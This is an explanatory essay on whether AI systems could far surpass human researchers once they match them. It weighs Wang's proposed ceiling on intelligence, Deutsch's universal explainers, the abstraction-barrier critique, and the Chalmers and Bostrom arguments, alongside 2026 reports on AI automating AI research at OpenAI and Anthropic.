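# Whether AI systems can become substantially better than humans at research after reaching human parity

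## What it means to match human researchers and to surpass them

Human parity in research is the point at which an AI system does all the work of research about as well as a competent human researcher. Some developers now have target dates for it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the company's target for an automated AI researcher. After parity, AI systems might stay near the human level or go far beyond it, and people who expect them to go beyond it disagree about how.

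Between 2011 and 2013, Alexander Kruel, who wrote on the community blog LessWrong as XiXiDu, emailed AI researchers and other scientists questions about AI surpassing human researchers. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) reproduces the wording. Kruel asked them to imagine an AI about as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming ("or better, perhaps unevenly"), and to say how much harder it would then be, for people or for AIs, to build one that is substantially better. He also asked whether AI would ever overwhelmingly outperform humans at ordinary academic research, as it was then about to do at trivia contests, or whether humans would always play an important part.

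Kruel interviewed more than thirty people. LessWrong's *interview series on risks from ai* lists among them Pei Wang, an AI theorist whose reply fits the view that intelligence has a ceiling near the human level. John Laird and Kristinn Thórisson also took part, and IIIM's *Experts’ Answers to Kruel’s Questions on the Risks of AI* describes both as seeing limits to the prospect of humanlike computers that control everything. That description is more about control than research, so it does little to answer Kruel's question. Any answer depends on what "as good as humans" and "substantially better" mean.

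### The steps of research

Research involves choosing a question, forming hypotheses, designing and running experiments, analysing the results, and persuading other people that the results hold. Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, lists similar steps for AI research: decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, divides the work more coarsely into engineering (writing the code, setting up the infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research proper.

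There is no strong reason to expect an AI system to reach the human level at all of these together. Developers train current systems largely by rewarding successful attempts, which works best when success is quick and easy to check, as when a program either runs or crashes. Research judgement, the skill of choosing good questions, is harder to train this way. Whether a question was a good choice may become clear only years later and depends partly on what other scientists do with the result, and nobody learns how the neglected questions would have turned out. Hypotheses are easy to produce in bulk, but testing one is only as easy as running the experiment, which in a wet laboratory also requires hands and instruments. Persuasion depends only partly on good writing, since readers also want to know who takes responsibility for a claim.

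OpenAI used the Epoch AI list to sort the output of its own coding agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by writing code, running it and reading the results. In January 2026 the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and the monitoring of runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. This is weak evidence that agents plan badly, because OpenAI measured the volume of text and a plan takes fewer words than a program. The share may only reflect what researchers ask agents to do.

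Uneven progress matters because the steps that AI does not speed up end up taking most of the time. Suppose that choosing questions and steering the project takes a tenth of a team's time, and AI does everything else ten times faster. The project then takes 0.1 + 0.9/10 = 0.19 of the original time, making it a little over five times faster. Even if AI did everything else instantly, the project would be only ten times faster. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up a growing share of its own researchers' effort.

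Because of the same unevenness, a system that has only just reached the human level at its weakest step of research will probably have passed it some time ago at others. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, predicts that the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as one human across most cognitive tasks, will already be superhuman at many of them. An AI at parity across the whole of research would therefore most likely be a somewhat better researcher than the people it had matched. Kruel's "perhaps unevenly" allows for that, but whether AI can gain a large lead remains an open question.

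### Quality, speed and numbers

One researcher, human or artificial, can outdo another by thinking better, with better hypotheses, proofs, concepts or choices of experiment, step for step. A mechanic who listens to an engine and replaces the one worn part has this quality advantage over an apprentice who swaps parts until the noise stops.

A speed advantage means doing the same thinking in less time. For example, two translators may produce equally good versions of a letter, one in an hour and the other in a day.

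A collective advantage comes from many workers who share what they find. Fifty volunteers with radios will usually find a lost walker sooner than one volunteer would, even though none of the fifty is any better at searching. The radios add to the advantage of numbers because once one volunteer spots a footprint, the others can stop searching in the wrong place. With AI, the workers are copies of a system running in parallel.

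Software is fairly easy to speed up and copy. Genewein and colleagues list six properties of digital systems that grow with computing power and that biological brains cannot scale in the same way. Such systems can take in and put out information faster, process it faster, hold far more in working memory, move between computers, copy themselves along with everything they have learned, and share experience at high bandwidth. Larger working memory comes closest to an advantage in quality, since a system that keeps a whole literature in view may notice a connection that no human reader would. The list does not include better judgement, but it covers only what more or better hardware brings, so the omission does not imply that judgement cannot improve.

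When a laboratory publishes ten years' worth of results in one year, it can be hard for outsiders to tell whether its AI is smarter, faster, or more numerous. The differences become clear when the work runs into problems. Faster thinking doesn't speed up a cell culture that needs a week to grow, and a thousand copies that all misjudge a question in the same way may do little better than one.

### AGI, ASI and the distance between them

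Genewein and colleagues offer an unusually concrete standard for judging whether AI is "substantially better" than humans. (Two of them, Shane Legg and Laurent Orseau, were among Kruel's interviewees.) They define AGI as a system roughly as intelligent as a single human, meaning that it performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a system that outperforms large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks and in virtually all domains of human activity. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, are not ASI because each excels in only one domain.

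They add a test to make the definition more concrete. An ASI should reliably outperform a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and it should do so perhaps ten or more times faster. Even with 10,000 experts, the ASI would have to outdo 100,000 person-years of work within about a year.

The imaginary experts have only the technology and textbooks of 2010. Without a fixed year, the standard would keep moving as better tools made people more capable, and in the extreme case the experts could meet any challenge by building an ASI and having it do the job. Genewein and colleagues also considered a stricter definition, under which a system counts as an ASI once adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference to its performance. They set it aside, partly because people might wrongly conclude that humans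 would then be obsolete. Humans would still have to direct such a system towards results they find worthwhile.

The Legg-Hutter score, a theoretical measure of intelligence, underlies the terms AGI and ASI. It is an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, with more weight on the simpler ones. Nobody can calculate it in practice, and the DeepMind group uses it only as a guide. The group takes from it the idea that intelligence is a continuum, so AGI and ASI are regions on a scale and don't need exact borders.

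Human parity in research falls between AGI and ASI. A competent researcher is well above the median human at research, so parity there requires more than AGI does, at least within science. Genewein and colleagues say that a system at expert level across a broad range of tasks would arguably already be a form of superintelligence, though it would fall short of their own bar for ASI. An AI could therefore be "substantially better" than human researchers in Kruel's sense, for example by matching a good university department, and still be far below ASI.

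Under this definition, a single ASI may consist of millions of instances working in parallel, and none of them has to think better than a human expert. One possible route to ASI is therefore to run many copies of an expert-level system, which might pass the test together if they could coordinate well enough. Whether they could is disputed.

### How near parity AI is in late 2026

AI developers report that their systems have not yet matched human researchers in AI research but are getting closer. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The company says that by mid-August its agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour workdays of work for every workday of human labour in its research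 organisation. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly cautions that this figure shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

When agents successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, humans intervened at least once in more than half of them. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

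Anthropic published a different measure on 17 September, using a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL3, the AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that, by Anthropic's figures, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the measured work was at AL3 or higher, and none was at AL5.

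According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, Anthropic based the 26% figure on about 15,000 tasks drawn from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026. It sorted the tasks into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level of automation. The figure is therefore Anthropic's assessment of its own work, made with its own product. It also doesn't show which tasks Claude leads. If they are the routine ones, humans could still be choosing all the research questions.

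METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an outside check on 5 November, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR's team spent eleven weeks on internal data and interviewed roughly fifteen employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI. The factor of two is uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included in the comparison.

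Employees estimated a much larger effect. In informal polls and interviews, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence. Still, the two figures conflict less than they appear to, because if AI made just over half of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the whole would go twice as fast. Work that needs human attention is a likely candidate for the rest. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports Anthropic's finding that its agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input.

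METR's assessment is independent, but outsiders cannot retrace its reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The assessment also measures acceleration, which does not establish parity, since a better microscope speeds up research too. METR found that AI mainly assisted human researchers, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. All of these figures concern AI research, most of which takes place on computers, so they are a poor guide to how near parity is in chemistry or medicine.

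### Which question each view answers

Four views dominate the argument about what comes after parity, and their holders often talk past one another because they are answering different questions.

The view that intelligence has an upper limit near the human level is about the principles of intelligence, meaning the general mechanism by which a system learns and reasons, apart from what it has learned and the hardware it runs on. On this view, no such mechanism could be much better than the one humans already have, although a machine using the same principles might run faster and know more. The opposing view is that a much better mechanism could exist. Someone may accept this and still think a mind that used it would be extremely hard to build, which is the difficulty Kruel asked about.

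People who think speed, copies and shared knowledge are enough don't need to settle that dispute. They ask whether a great many fast researchers of human quality could together go far beyond what human science can do. Genewein and colleagues call a plateau near human intelligence unlikely, "at least" for collectives of AI systems, which shows that their confidence rests much more on what collectives can do than on the quality of a single mind.

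The view that experiments, data and resources set the pace of research is about how much sooner discoveries would arrive with more or better researchers. Someone can believe in vastly superior minds and still expect a ten-year clinical trial to take ten years. Someone can also accept a ceiling on the principles of intelligence and expect a million copies of a good chemist to transform chemistry. This second position does conflict with the view that experiments set the pace, and the disagreement is about how much of research is thinking and how much is waiting for results.

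## The view that intelligence has an upper limit near the human level

Pei Wang of Temple University expects machines to become as intelligent as people but doubts that they can become much more intelligent. Asked about the step beyond parity in Kruel's *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3*, Wang said that an AI could have more powerful hardware and more knowledge than people, and could therefore solve more problems. But he saw no evidence that it could be substantially better in "the principles defining intelligence". *Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity* (Wang, Liu and Dougherty, 2018) gives the reasoning at length.

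### Intelligence as a rate of learning

Wang and his co-authors begin with an imaginary score, S(t), for how well a general-purpose system solves problems at time t. They admit that such a score would be hard to define, but assume for the sake of argument that it exists. They measure intelligence by S′(t), the rate at which the score is rising, because they think intelligence has more to do with learning to solve problems than with already being able to solve them. If the score itself measured intelligence, they argue, a pocket calculator would count as intelligent at arithmetic.

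They then describe four types of system. The letters stand for the colours of the lines on their graph: blue, pink, green and red.

| Type | Problem-solving score S(t) | Rate of learning S′(t) | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Constant | Zero | Traditional software |
| P | Rises towards a fixed limit | Positive, but shrinks towards zero | Most machine-learning algorithms |
| G | Rises without limit | A positive constant | Many AGI projects, including Wang's own |
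| R | Rises exponentially | Rises exponentially | None |

The two measures can rank the same systems in opposite orders. Suppose a B-type program always scores 100, while a G-type learner starts at 10 and gains two points a year. The program will solve more problems for the first 45 years, even though it never learns. The difference matters less among people. Most children start with similar abilities, so a child who scores higher than others of the same age has probably learned faster. Machines can start with any score, so a high score is poor evidence that they learn quickly.

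This explains why Kruel's interviewees could give such different answers. Paul Cohen of the University of Arizona told him that it isn't hard to do better than humans, and pointed to chess programs, early expert systems and Google's search engine. Wang would agree that all of these have a high S, but a chess program that plays the same way after its thousandth game as after its first has an S′ of zero.

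An R-type system would be the runaway machine described in popular writing about the "singularity", and Wang and colleagues don't believe anyone can build one. They point out that people who cite exponential growth in AI never cite a system that achieved it by improving itself. That was a reasonable objection in 2018, but it is harder to apply now that AI systems help to build their successors. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that AI is already doing this by creating better training data. It is partly a matter of definition whether a chain of models, each helping to train the next, counts as one system that improves itself.

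Even if R-type systems are impossible, it doesn't follow that intelligence has a limit near the human level. A G-type system learns at a constant rate, but that rate can be any size, and a machine that learned a thousand times as fast as a person would still be G-type. Faster hardware would also raise the rate. If a system can learn from a textbook by computation alone, doubling the computer's speed halves the time it needs, which doubles S′. So by Wang's own measure, machines could become far more intelligent than people without any new principle, and his claim of a ceiling needs a further argument.

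### Built-in mechanism and acquired skill

The further argument depends on separating how a system learns from what it has learned. Wang, Liu and Dougherty call the first the meta-level, which consists of procedures that are mostly built in and don't depend on experience. They call the second the object level, which consists of the beliefs and skills a system picks up over its life. They call an AI human-level if its meta-level resembles that of the human mind. Its beliefs and skills might have little in common with any person's, since it would have a different body and history.

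Wang's own program, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), illustrates what a mechanism in this sense might be. Its design follows from his definition of intelligence as the ability to adapt to the environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. He gave this definition in *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser, 2012), an exchange of letters with Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI safety. For Wang, a system that always had a suitable algorithm and enough time to run it would be an ordinary computer.

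NARS therefore treats no belief about the world as certain, and gives each one two numbers, frequency and confidence. Frequency is the share of the evidence so far that is positive, so if nine out of ten observed swans were white, "swans are white" has a frequency of 0.9. Confidence is the amount of evidence so far divided by the amount the system would have after a fixed number of further observations, so it approaches 1 as evidence accumulates but never reaches it. If that fixed number is one, ten swans give a confidence of 10/11, or about 0.91, and a hundred give 100/101.

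The program runs in a loop. It picks a concept from memory at random, with a bias towards those of high priority, and then picks a task and a belief connected with that concept. It draws one inference from the pair, adjusts the priorities according to how useful the step was, and stores any new tasks that result. The program never has time to follow up everything, so it uses the priorities to choose what to work on.

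In Wang's division, the loop and the rules of inference belong to the mechanism, while experience shapes the beliefs and many of the priorities. Choosing which research question deserves effort depends on priorities, so if a system can learn good priorities, research judgement is largely an acquired skill. Two systems with identical mechanisms could differ in judgement as much as a veteran chemist and a student do. Even if the mechanism has a ceiling, AI systems could therefore still have an advantage over humans in quality, as well as in speed and numbers.

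A system might also try to improve its own mechanism, but Wang and his co-authors expect little from this. It could try many designs and keep the best, but they think this usually takes unrealistic amounts of time and memory and carries serious risks. They don't think it would be a breakthrough for a system to rewrite its own source code either, because some programming languages have allowed this for many years, and in others changing a program's data can have the same effect. They add that existing machine-learning techniques suit object-level tasks, and that human mental mechanisms came from evolution, a slow process in which many lives were lost.

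The point about trying out designs is somewhat weaker now, because AI companies try out designs on a large scale, with AI agents handling much of the engineering. Genewein and colleagues report that over the past decade, better algorithms have cut the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance by a factor of about three a year, mostly through many small changes. At that rate, a task would need about 59,000 times less computing power after ten years. These are improvements in how machines learn, so they bear on the meta-level. Wang could answer that all this progress has been below the human level, where nobody disputes that there is room to improve.

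### The proposed upper bound

Wang and his co-authors hypothesize that the measurement of intelligence works like membership in a fuzzy concept, "with an upper-bound not much higher than the human-level". A fuzzy concept, such as "tall", is one that things can belong to by degrees. A man of 175 centimetres belongs to it partly, while a man of 200 centimetres belongs fully, which is the highest degree of membership possible.

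However, the comparison shows a weakness in the hypothesis. A man of 230 centimetres does not belong to the category "tall" any more than a man of 200 centimetres does, but he is still taller and can reach a higher shelf. Likewise, an AI might not belong to the category "intelligent things" any more than a person does, yet still have a mechanism that learns much more from the same evidence. The limit on membership comes from how concepts work, so to show that the mechanism is also limited, Wang would need a reason why no way of learning can be much better than the human one.

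Wang and his co-authors support their view mostly by criticizing the common argument that since humans are far above mice, something could be as far above humans. They say this argument mixes up two kinds of improvement. More knowledge, skills or computing power can raise S from any starting point. But to be above humans at the meta-level, a system would need "a completely different thinking mechanism" that was better for adaptation. They can't rule out such a mechanism, but have seen no solid evidence for one.

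They are right that no observation of mice or chess programs establishes that a better mechanism exists. But the lack of evidence counts equally against a firm ceiling, as they acknowledge by calling it a hypothesis. Requiring a completely different mechanism is also a very demanding standard. An AI that learned by broadly human methods, but weighed evidence without bias and could keep a thousand considerations in mind at once, might be a much better scientist without meeting it. They accept that engineers, or the systems themselves, could keep improving AI after it reaches the human level, so the dispute is partly about which improvements count as improvements in intelligence.

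In 2012, Muehlhauser defined intelligence as the capacity to use resources efficiently to achieve goals, and asked Wang whether humans were "very close to a natural ceiling" on that ability. Wang's next letter dealt with AI safety and did not answer him. The question matters because a ceiling on efficiency would limit research far more than a ceiling on how fully a system can fit the concept of intelligence.

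William Uther, a computer scientist whom Kruel also interviewed, suggested that people might turn out to be close to optimal problem solvers, given the resources they allocate to a problem. In that case, massively superhuman ability across many fields might not be possible. But this would be a limit on efficiency, so what a system could achieve would still depend on its resources. A brain runs on roughly the power of a dim light bulb, and a data centre can draw tens of millions of times as much. Even if no system could use a brain's resources better than a brain does, one with far more resources might greatly outperform it. Uther presented the idea as one possible outcome, and elsewhere in Kruel's Q&A he describes humans as "a long way from optimal" in absolute terms.

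### Humans as universal explainers

David Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford, proposes a different limit on how far other minds could surpass ours. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that humans are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that can be understood. If he is right, no AI could have explanations that humans could never understand.

Deutsch draws on the theory of computation. In the 1930s Alan Turing described a simple machine that could carry out any computation that any other machine could, given enough time and memory. For the same reason, a cheap laptop with enough storage can run any program that a supercomputer can, only more slowly. Deutsch thinks this kind of universality tends to arrive in a single jump. A tally system needs more marks as numbers grow, and Roman numerals need new symbols. Ten digits and a rule about their positions can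 express every whole number, so no later system can express more.

Deutsch argues that human thought made a similar jump when people became able to create explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses, a process that is not limited to particular subjects. If no human could follow an AI's explanation, the reason might be that it had too many parts to keep in mind or took too long to work through. People can already deal with both problems by using paper and computers, and might one day add memory and speed to the brain itself. If no amount of help were enough, part of the world would be closed to human explanation in principle, an idea Deutsch regards as little different from belief in the supernatural. He concludes that minds can differ in speed, memory and knowledge, but that an AI could not have a higher kind of understanding.

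A critic can accept that both minds are universal and still expect an enormous difference in how many steps they need. For example, opening a lock with 100 two-position switches by trying every setting could take up to 2¹⁰⁰ attempts, or about 10³⁰. At a billion attempts a second, that would take around 40 trillion years. If the lock clicks faintly whenever a switch is in the right position, someone who notices the click can open it with at most 100 flips. Both methods can run on the same computer at the same speed and will eventually open the lock, but only the second is fast enough to work in practice.

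Deutsch can reasonably reply that a better method is knowledge, and knowledge can spread. Once someone has noticed the click, anyone can learn to listen for it. If an AI solves problems in far fewer steps than people do, it must be using methods that people could understand and adopt, or run on their own computers, so its lead would be real but would not make it a different kind of mind.

This reply works for methods that someone can write down, but less well for the judgement of experienced researchers, who often can't explain why one experiment looks more promising than another. It also does little to address the pace of research. If an AI keeps finding new methods sooner than people can learn the old ones, it will stay ahead, even if people could catch up given unlimited time.

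Deutsch's argument also needs a stronger kind of universality than Turing's theory provides. A clerk could work through a chess program with pencil and paper and arrive at an excellent move without knowing why it was good. Being able to carry out any computation therefore doesn't guarantee being able to understand what it does. The claim that human understanding is also universal is a conjecture, which the success of science supports to some extent but no theorem establishes.

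Even if the conjecture is true, it is no reason to doubt that AI could be very productive, since more computing power brings both speed and memory. Deutsch's argument is mainly about whether people could eventually understand what AI discovers.

### Whether AI can form new concepts

Some critics propose a different limit, an abstraction barrier, which would apply to AI systems that learn from human writing and data. They think these systems can rearrange and extend the concepts in their training material but can't form fundamentally new ones. Unlike Wang's ceiling, this barrier wouldn't rule out some other kind of machine surpassing human thought.

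*Artificial intelligence for science* (2024) bases the claim on a distinction between easy and hard problems. It calls a problem easy if it is clear from the start what to optimise and what sort of tools might do it. Such a problem may still take a lot of engineering, as protein structures and fusion reactor design did. The hard problem is to come up with the concepts that make a question answerable. Relativity, genetics and the periodic table needed such concepts, and the paper denies that great scientists are merely "extraordinary optimizers of ordinary optimization problems".

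Old concepts can mislead researchers, as they did the nineteenth-century physician William Farr. Farr mapped cholera deaths across London and found them most common on low ground. Like most doctors of his time, he blamed bad air, which he thought collected there. In fact, the low districts were closer to the polluted Thames. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* argues that an AI trained on Farr's records could have found subtler correlations and made useful predictions, but would still have been limited to his categories. Most machine-learning systems learn by reducing their prediction errors on data that someone else has already sorted into categories.

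But Farr's contemporary John Snow, a London doctor, got beyond those categories. He compared deaths among households supplied by different water companies, and found far more where the company drew from the dirty part of the river. This took a different hypothesis and new data, which he collected himself. An AI that can request new measurements may be able to do the same, though neither an AI nor a person could do it with only Farr's tables.

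The history of relativity presents a harder problem for AI. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the ether, but an experiment by Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through it. Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects shrink slightly as they move through the ether, while Albert Einstein abandoned the ether and revised the concepts of space and time. Asimov Press notes that both theories initially explained the known data about equally well. An AI system that judged theories only by how well they fit the data would have had little reason to prefer Einstein's.

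The AI researcher Tom Zahavy draws a similar lesson, according to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might*. He argues that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves algorithms, needs an error signal it can reduce step by step, which Einstein never had. The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana that automates research workflows, only recombines existing concepts. Zahavy also thinks language models lack the contact with the physical world that gives the symbols of physics their meaning. He suggests that world models, which learn to simulate how an environment behaves, might remedy this, so he doesn't regard the barrier as permanent.

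A designer can have a machine compare theories by their simplicity as well as their prediction error. Simplicity was much of what recommended Einstein's theory at first. The argument from relativity therefore shows that accurate prediction isn't enough, but it doesn't show that machines can't invent concepts. Nobody has a formula for telling in advance which kind of simplicity will prove fruitful.

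One thought experiment about this disagreement involves a language model trained only on texts written before 1687, when Isaac Newton published his laws of motion and gravitation. Its training data would include Kepler's description of the planets' orbits and Galileo's work on falling bodies. People who believe in the barrier expect the model to summarise Kepler and Galileo very well, but not to go beyond them by working out that a single force governs both orbits and falling bodies.

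Newton had also read only pre-Newtonian texts. He could observe the world and do experiments, but he took a great deal from other people. For example, Robert Hooke suggested to him in a letter that the Sun's pull weakens with the square of the distance. This makes it hard to say where recombination ends and a new concept begins. If a model joined Hooke's suggestion to Kepler's laws and derived the orbits, critics would disagree about whether this was a discovery or clever recombination.

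Researchers at Harvard and MIT ran a related experiment on a much smaller scale, described in The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study*. They trained a model to predict the orbits of planets, then tested whether it had learned the Newtonian mechanics behind them. It predicted the orbits well but had not learned the law of gravitation. This is good evidence that a model can predict accurately without learning the underlying theory, but much weaker evidence about large language models, which train on a far wider range of material and can write programs to test a hypothesis.

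Models trained on historical text also exist. Researchers at the University of Zurich built one, Ranke-4B, from texts written before 1913, mainly to study how people of that time saw the world. To test whether such a model can make discoveries, someone would have to give it the observations available at the time and see whether it produces a theory that came later. A failure would be hard to interpret because far less text survives from before 1913 than from the internet age, so the model is generally weaker and might fail for that reason alone. A success could also be misleading if a later editor's footnote in the training data had revealed the theory.

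Recent results in mathematics are some evidence against the barrier, but they don't show that AI systems have passed it. Genewein and colleagues list several from 2026, including an AI-assisted proof about when solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, break down, and a proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, on the limits of quantum speed-ups. Human mathematicians had posed both problems, so they count as easy in the special sense above, however difficult they were to solve. A long proof may introduce useful new concepts, but its correctness alone doesn't show that it did.

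The premise that AI learns only from human concepts is also becoming less accurate. Genewein and colleagues expect that developers may get around a shortage of good human data by having systems learn from their own interactions with simulations and the real world. A system that learns from experiments could notice regularities that no one has named. It might still miss their importance, but it would no longer be limited to what people had written down.

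### How much research a ceiling would allow

The people who propose these limits mostly accept that AI could do much more research than humans. Wang, Liu and Dougherty say that the S(t) of a G-type system can grow to any level, and they expect AGI to exceed the human mind in total problem-solving ability. When they conclude that AGI will be at roughly the same level as human intelligence, "neither higher nor lower", they are referring to the mechanism. They deny that the machine would become incomprehensible, because its designers would have specified how it learns and would still understand in principle how it worked, even when it could solve far more problems than any person.

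Wang told Kruel that AI would never overwhelmingly outperform humans at every activity, because machines and people have different bodies, experiences and motives, and each will do some things better. That limit would still allow AI to be overwhelmingly better at most scientific work. For example, a person might remain the best judge of what an illness feels like while machines do nearly all the research into its cause.

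An abstraction barrier would be a more serious limit, since it would leave the deepest discoveries to people or to some future kind of AI. But most research doesn't require a new theory of space and time. *Artificial intelligence for science* counts new antibiotics among the successes of AI on easy problems. Asimov Press worries about "hypernormal science", in which AI keeps improving predictions within existing theories while scientists lose the ability to ask new kinds of question. That could be bad for science in the long run, but research output would be very high.

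Uther asked Kruel whether a research laboratory with fifty scientists has more than human intelligence, a question that applies to all of these views. If it doesn't, Uther was unsure that AI ever would. If it does, he wondered why laboratories hadn't already designed better laboratories, which would design better ones still, leading to runaway progress. Wang's distinction suggests an answer to the first question. The laboratory thinks by the same principles as each of its members, but it does far more research than any one of them could alone.

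## The view that much better minds are possible

The case for much better minds is indirect, because nobody can point to a working example of a thinking mechanism much better than the human one. Pei Wang says he has seen no solid evidence for such a mechanism. The best-known argument for much better minds concerns what would happen once AI systems became good at designing other AI systems.

### From human-level AI to far beyond it

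In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore build a better machine than people could, and that machine could build a better one still. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out this reasoning in premises so that critics could say where they thought it failed. By "AI" he means a system at least as intelligent as an average person. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and AI++ is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

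1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.

"Soon" means within decades. Each premise holds only if nothing, such as a war or a decision to stop, prevents intelligent systems from using their ability to create other such systems. Chalmers doesn't count extra speed as extra intelligence, so his argument is about quality.

He gives two reasons for the first premise. The brain is a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to simulate one closely. And evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it much faster. Kruel assumes this premise when he asks what follows parity, so only the other two premises are at issue for his question.

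The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't improve the process to produce geniuses. Once a brain simulation is accurate, making it more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent. Machine learning looks more promising, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. The need for an extendible method also suggests an answer to William Uther, who wondered why laboratories hadn't designed better laboratories. A laboratory's intelligence comes from its staff, and it has no method of producing more intelligent people.

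The second premise requires machine learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems, to keep working above the human level. Developers have been extending it for years, but mostly below that level. A system that learns to predict human writing might improve easily until it matched the best writers and then slow down, much as believers in the abstraction barrier expect. The premise is more plausible for a system that learns from experiments or from checking its own proofs, because such a system has no obvious stopping point at the human level.

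The third premise needs what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of AI is 10% more intelligent than the one that built it, then after 49 generations the AI is more than 100 times as intelligent as at the start. If the gains instead shrink by half each time, to 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, the AI never gets more than about 21% above its starting point.

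Chalmers thinks diminishing returns of this kind are perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. He replies that 10% more ability would probably bring breakthroughs worth much more than 10%, but he has no measurements to support this. The percentages also depend on the scale used to measure intelligence. He admits that if the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, such as a logarithmic one.

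To avoid relying on a single measure, Chalmers restates the argument with two specific abilities. The first must be one that can be used to improve itself, as programming might be if better programmers can build better programmers. The second is something people care about, such as solving scientific problems, and it must improve along with the first. This adds another obstacle, since AI could become vastly better at programming without becoming much better at chemistry. Chalmers expects enough abilities to improve together to make the result interesting, and he thinks design ability will at least help in building systems that have the others.

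He also finds little reason to believe in two other structural obstacles, that humans are already close to the limit of possible intelligence or that they are just short of being able to build anything smarter than themselves. A series of small improvements could get stuck at a design that no small change makes better, but a designer who sees a promising, very different design can switch directly to it. He thinks the most likely obstacles are motivational, because people might choose not to build smarter-than-human systems, or those systems might choose not to build successors.

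### Where evolution stopped

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of part of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence, explains his term "quality superintelligence". It means a mind that can do intellectual tasks that humans can't do in practice, though it need not be faster or better at the things humans already do. Bostrom compares this to the difference between humans and other animals, or between people with and without a particular mental ability. Someone who can't recognise faces, for example, gains little from more time to look at a photograph. If humans lack some ability of this kind, they may be unaware of it.

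David Deutsch would deny that any such ability is missing, since he regards humans as universal explainers. The analogy shows that time and memory don't always make up for a missing ability, but it doesn't refute him. Bostrom also thinks the form of the first superintelligence matters less in the long run, because very fast or very numerous minds could do the research needed to create better ones.

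He argues from evolution that humans are unlikely to be near the top of the range of possible intelligence. In a passage quoted in Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes*, he describes humanity as probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". Brains grew over millions of years, while people went from the first farms to computers in about ten thousand, or some 400 generations. The first species intelligent enough to start a civilisation would finish building it before evolution could make that species much smarter, so its intelligence is likely to be close to the minimum needed.

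Human brains also evolved under limits on energy and size. A brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, and a baby's head must fit through its mother's pelvis. A computer can fill a warehouse and draw its power from a dedicated plant. It can also send signals at a large fraction of the speed of light, while the fastest nerve fibres carry them at around 120 metres a second. In "Superintelligence", an essay for the website Edge, Bostrom (2009) estimated that an artificial neuron could work a million times faster than a biological one. He added that better architectures and learning algorithms, though harder to predict, might matter even more. He also called human brain power arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops.

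All this is a good reason to doubt that humans are the most intelligent things possible, which would be a remarkable coincidence. But it is a weaker reply to Wang, because even if evolution never reached the limit on the principles of intelligence, that limit could still lie just above the human level.

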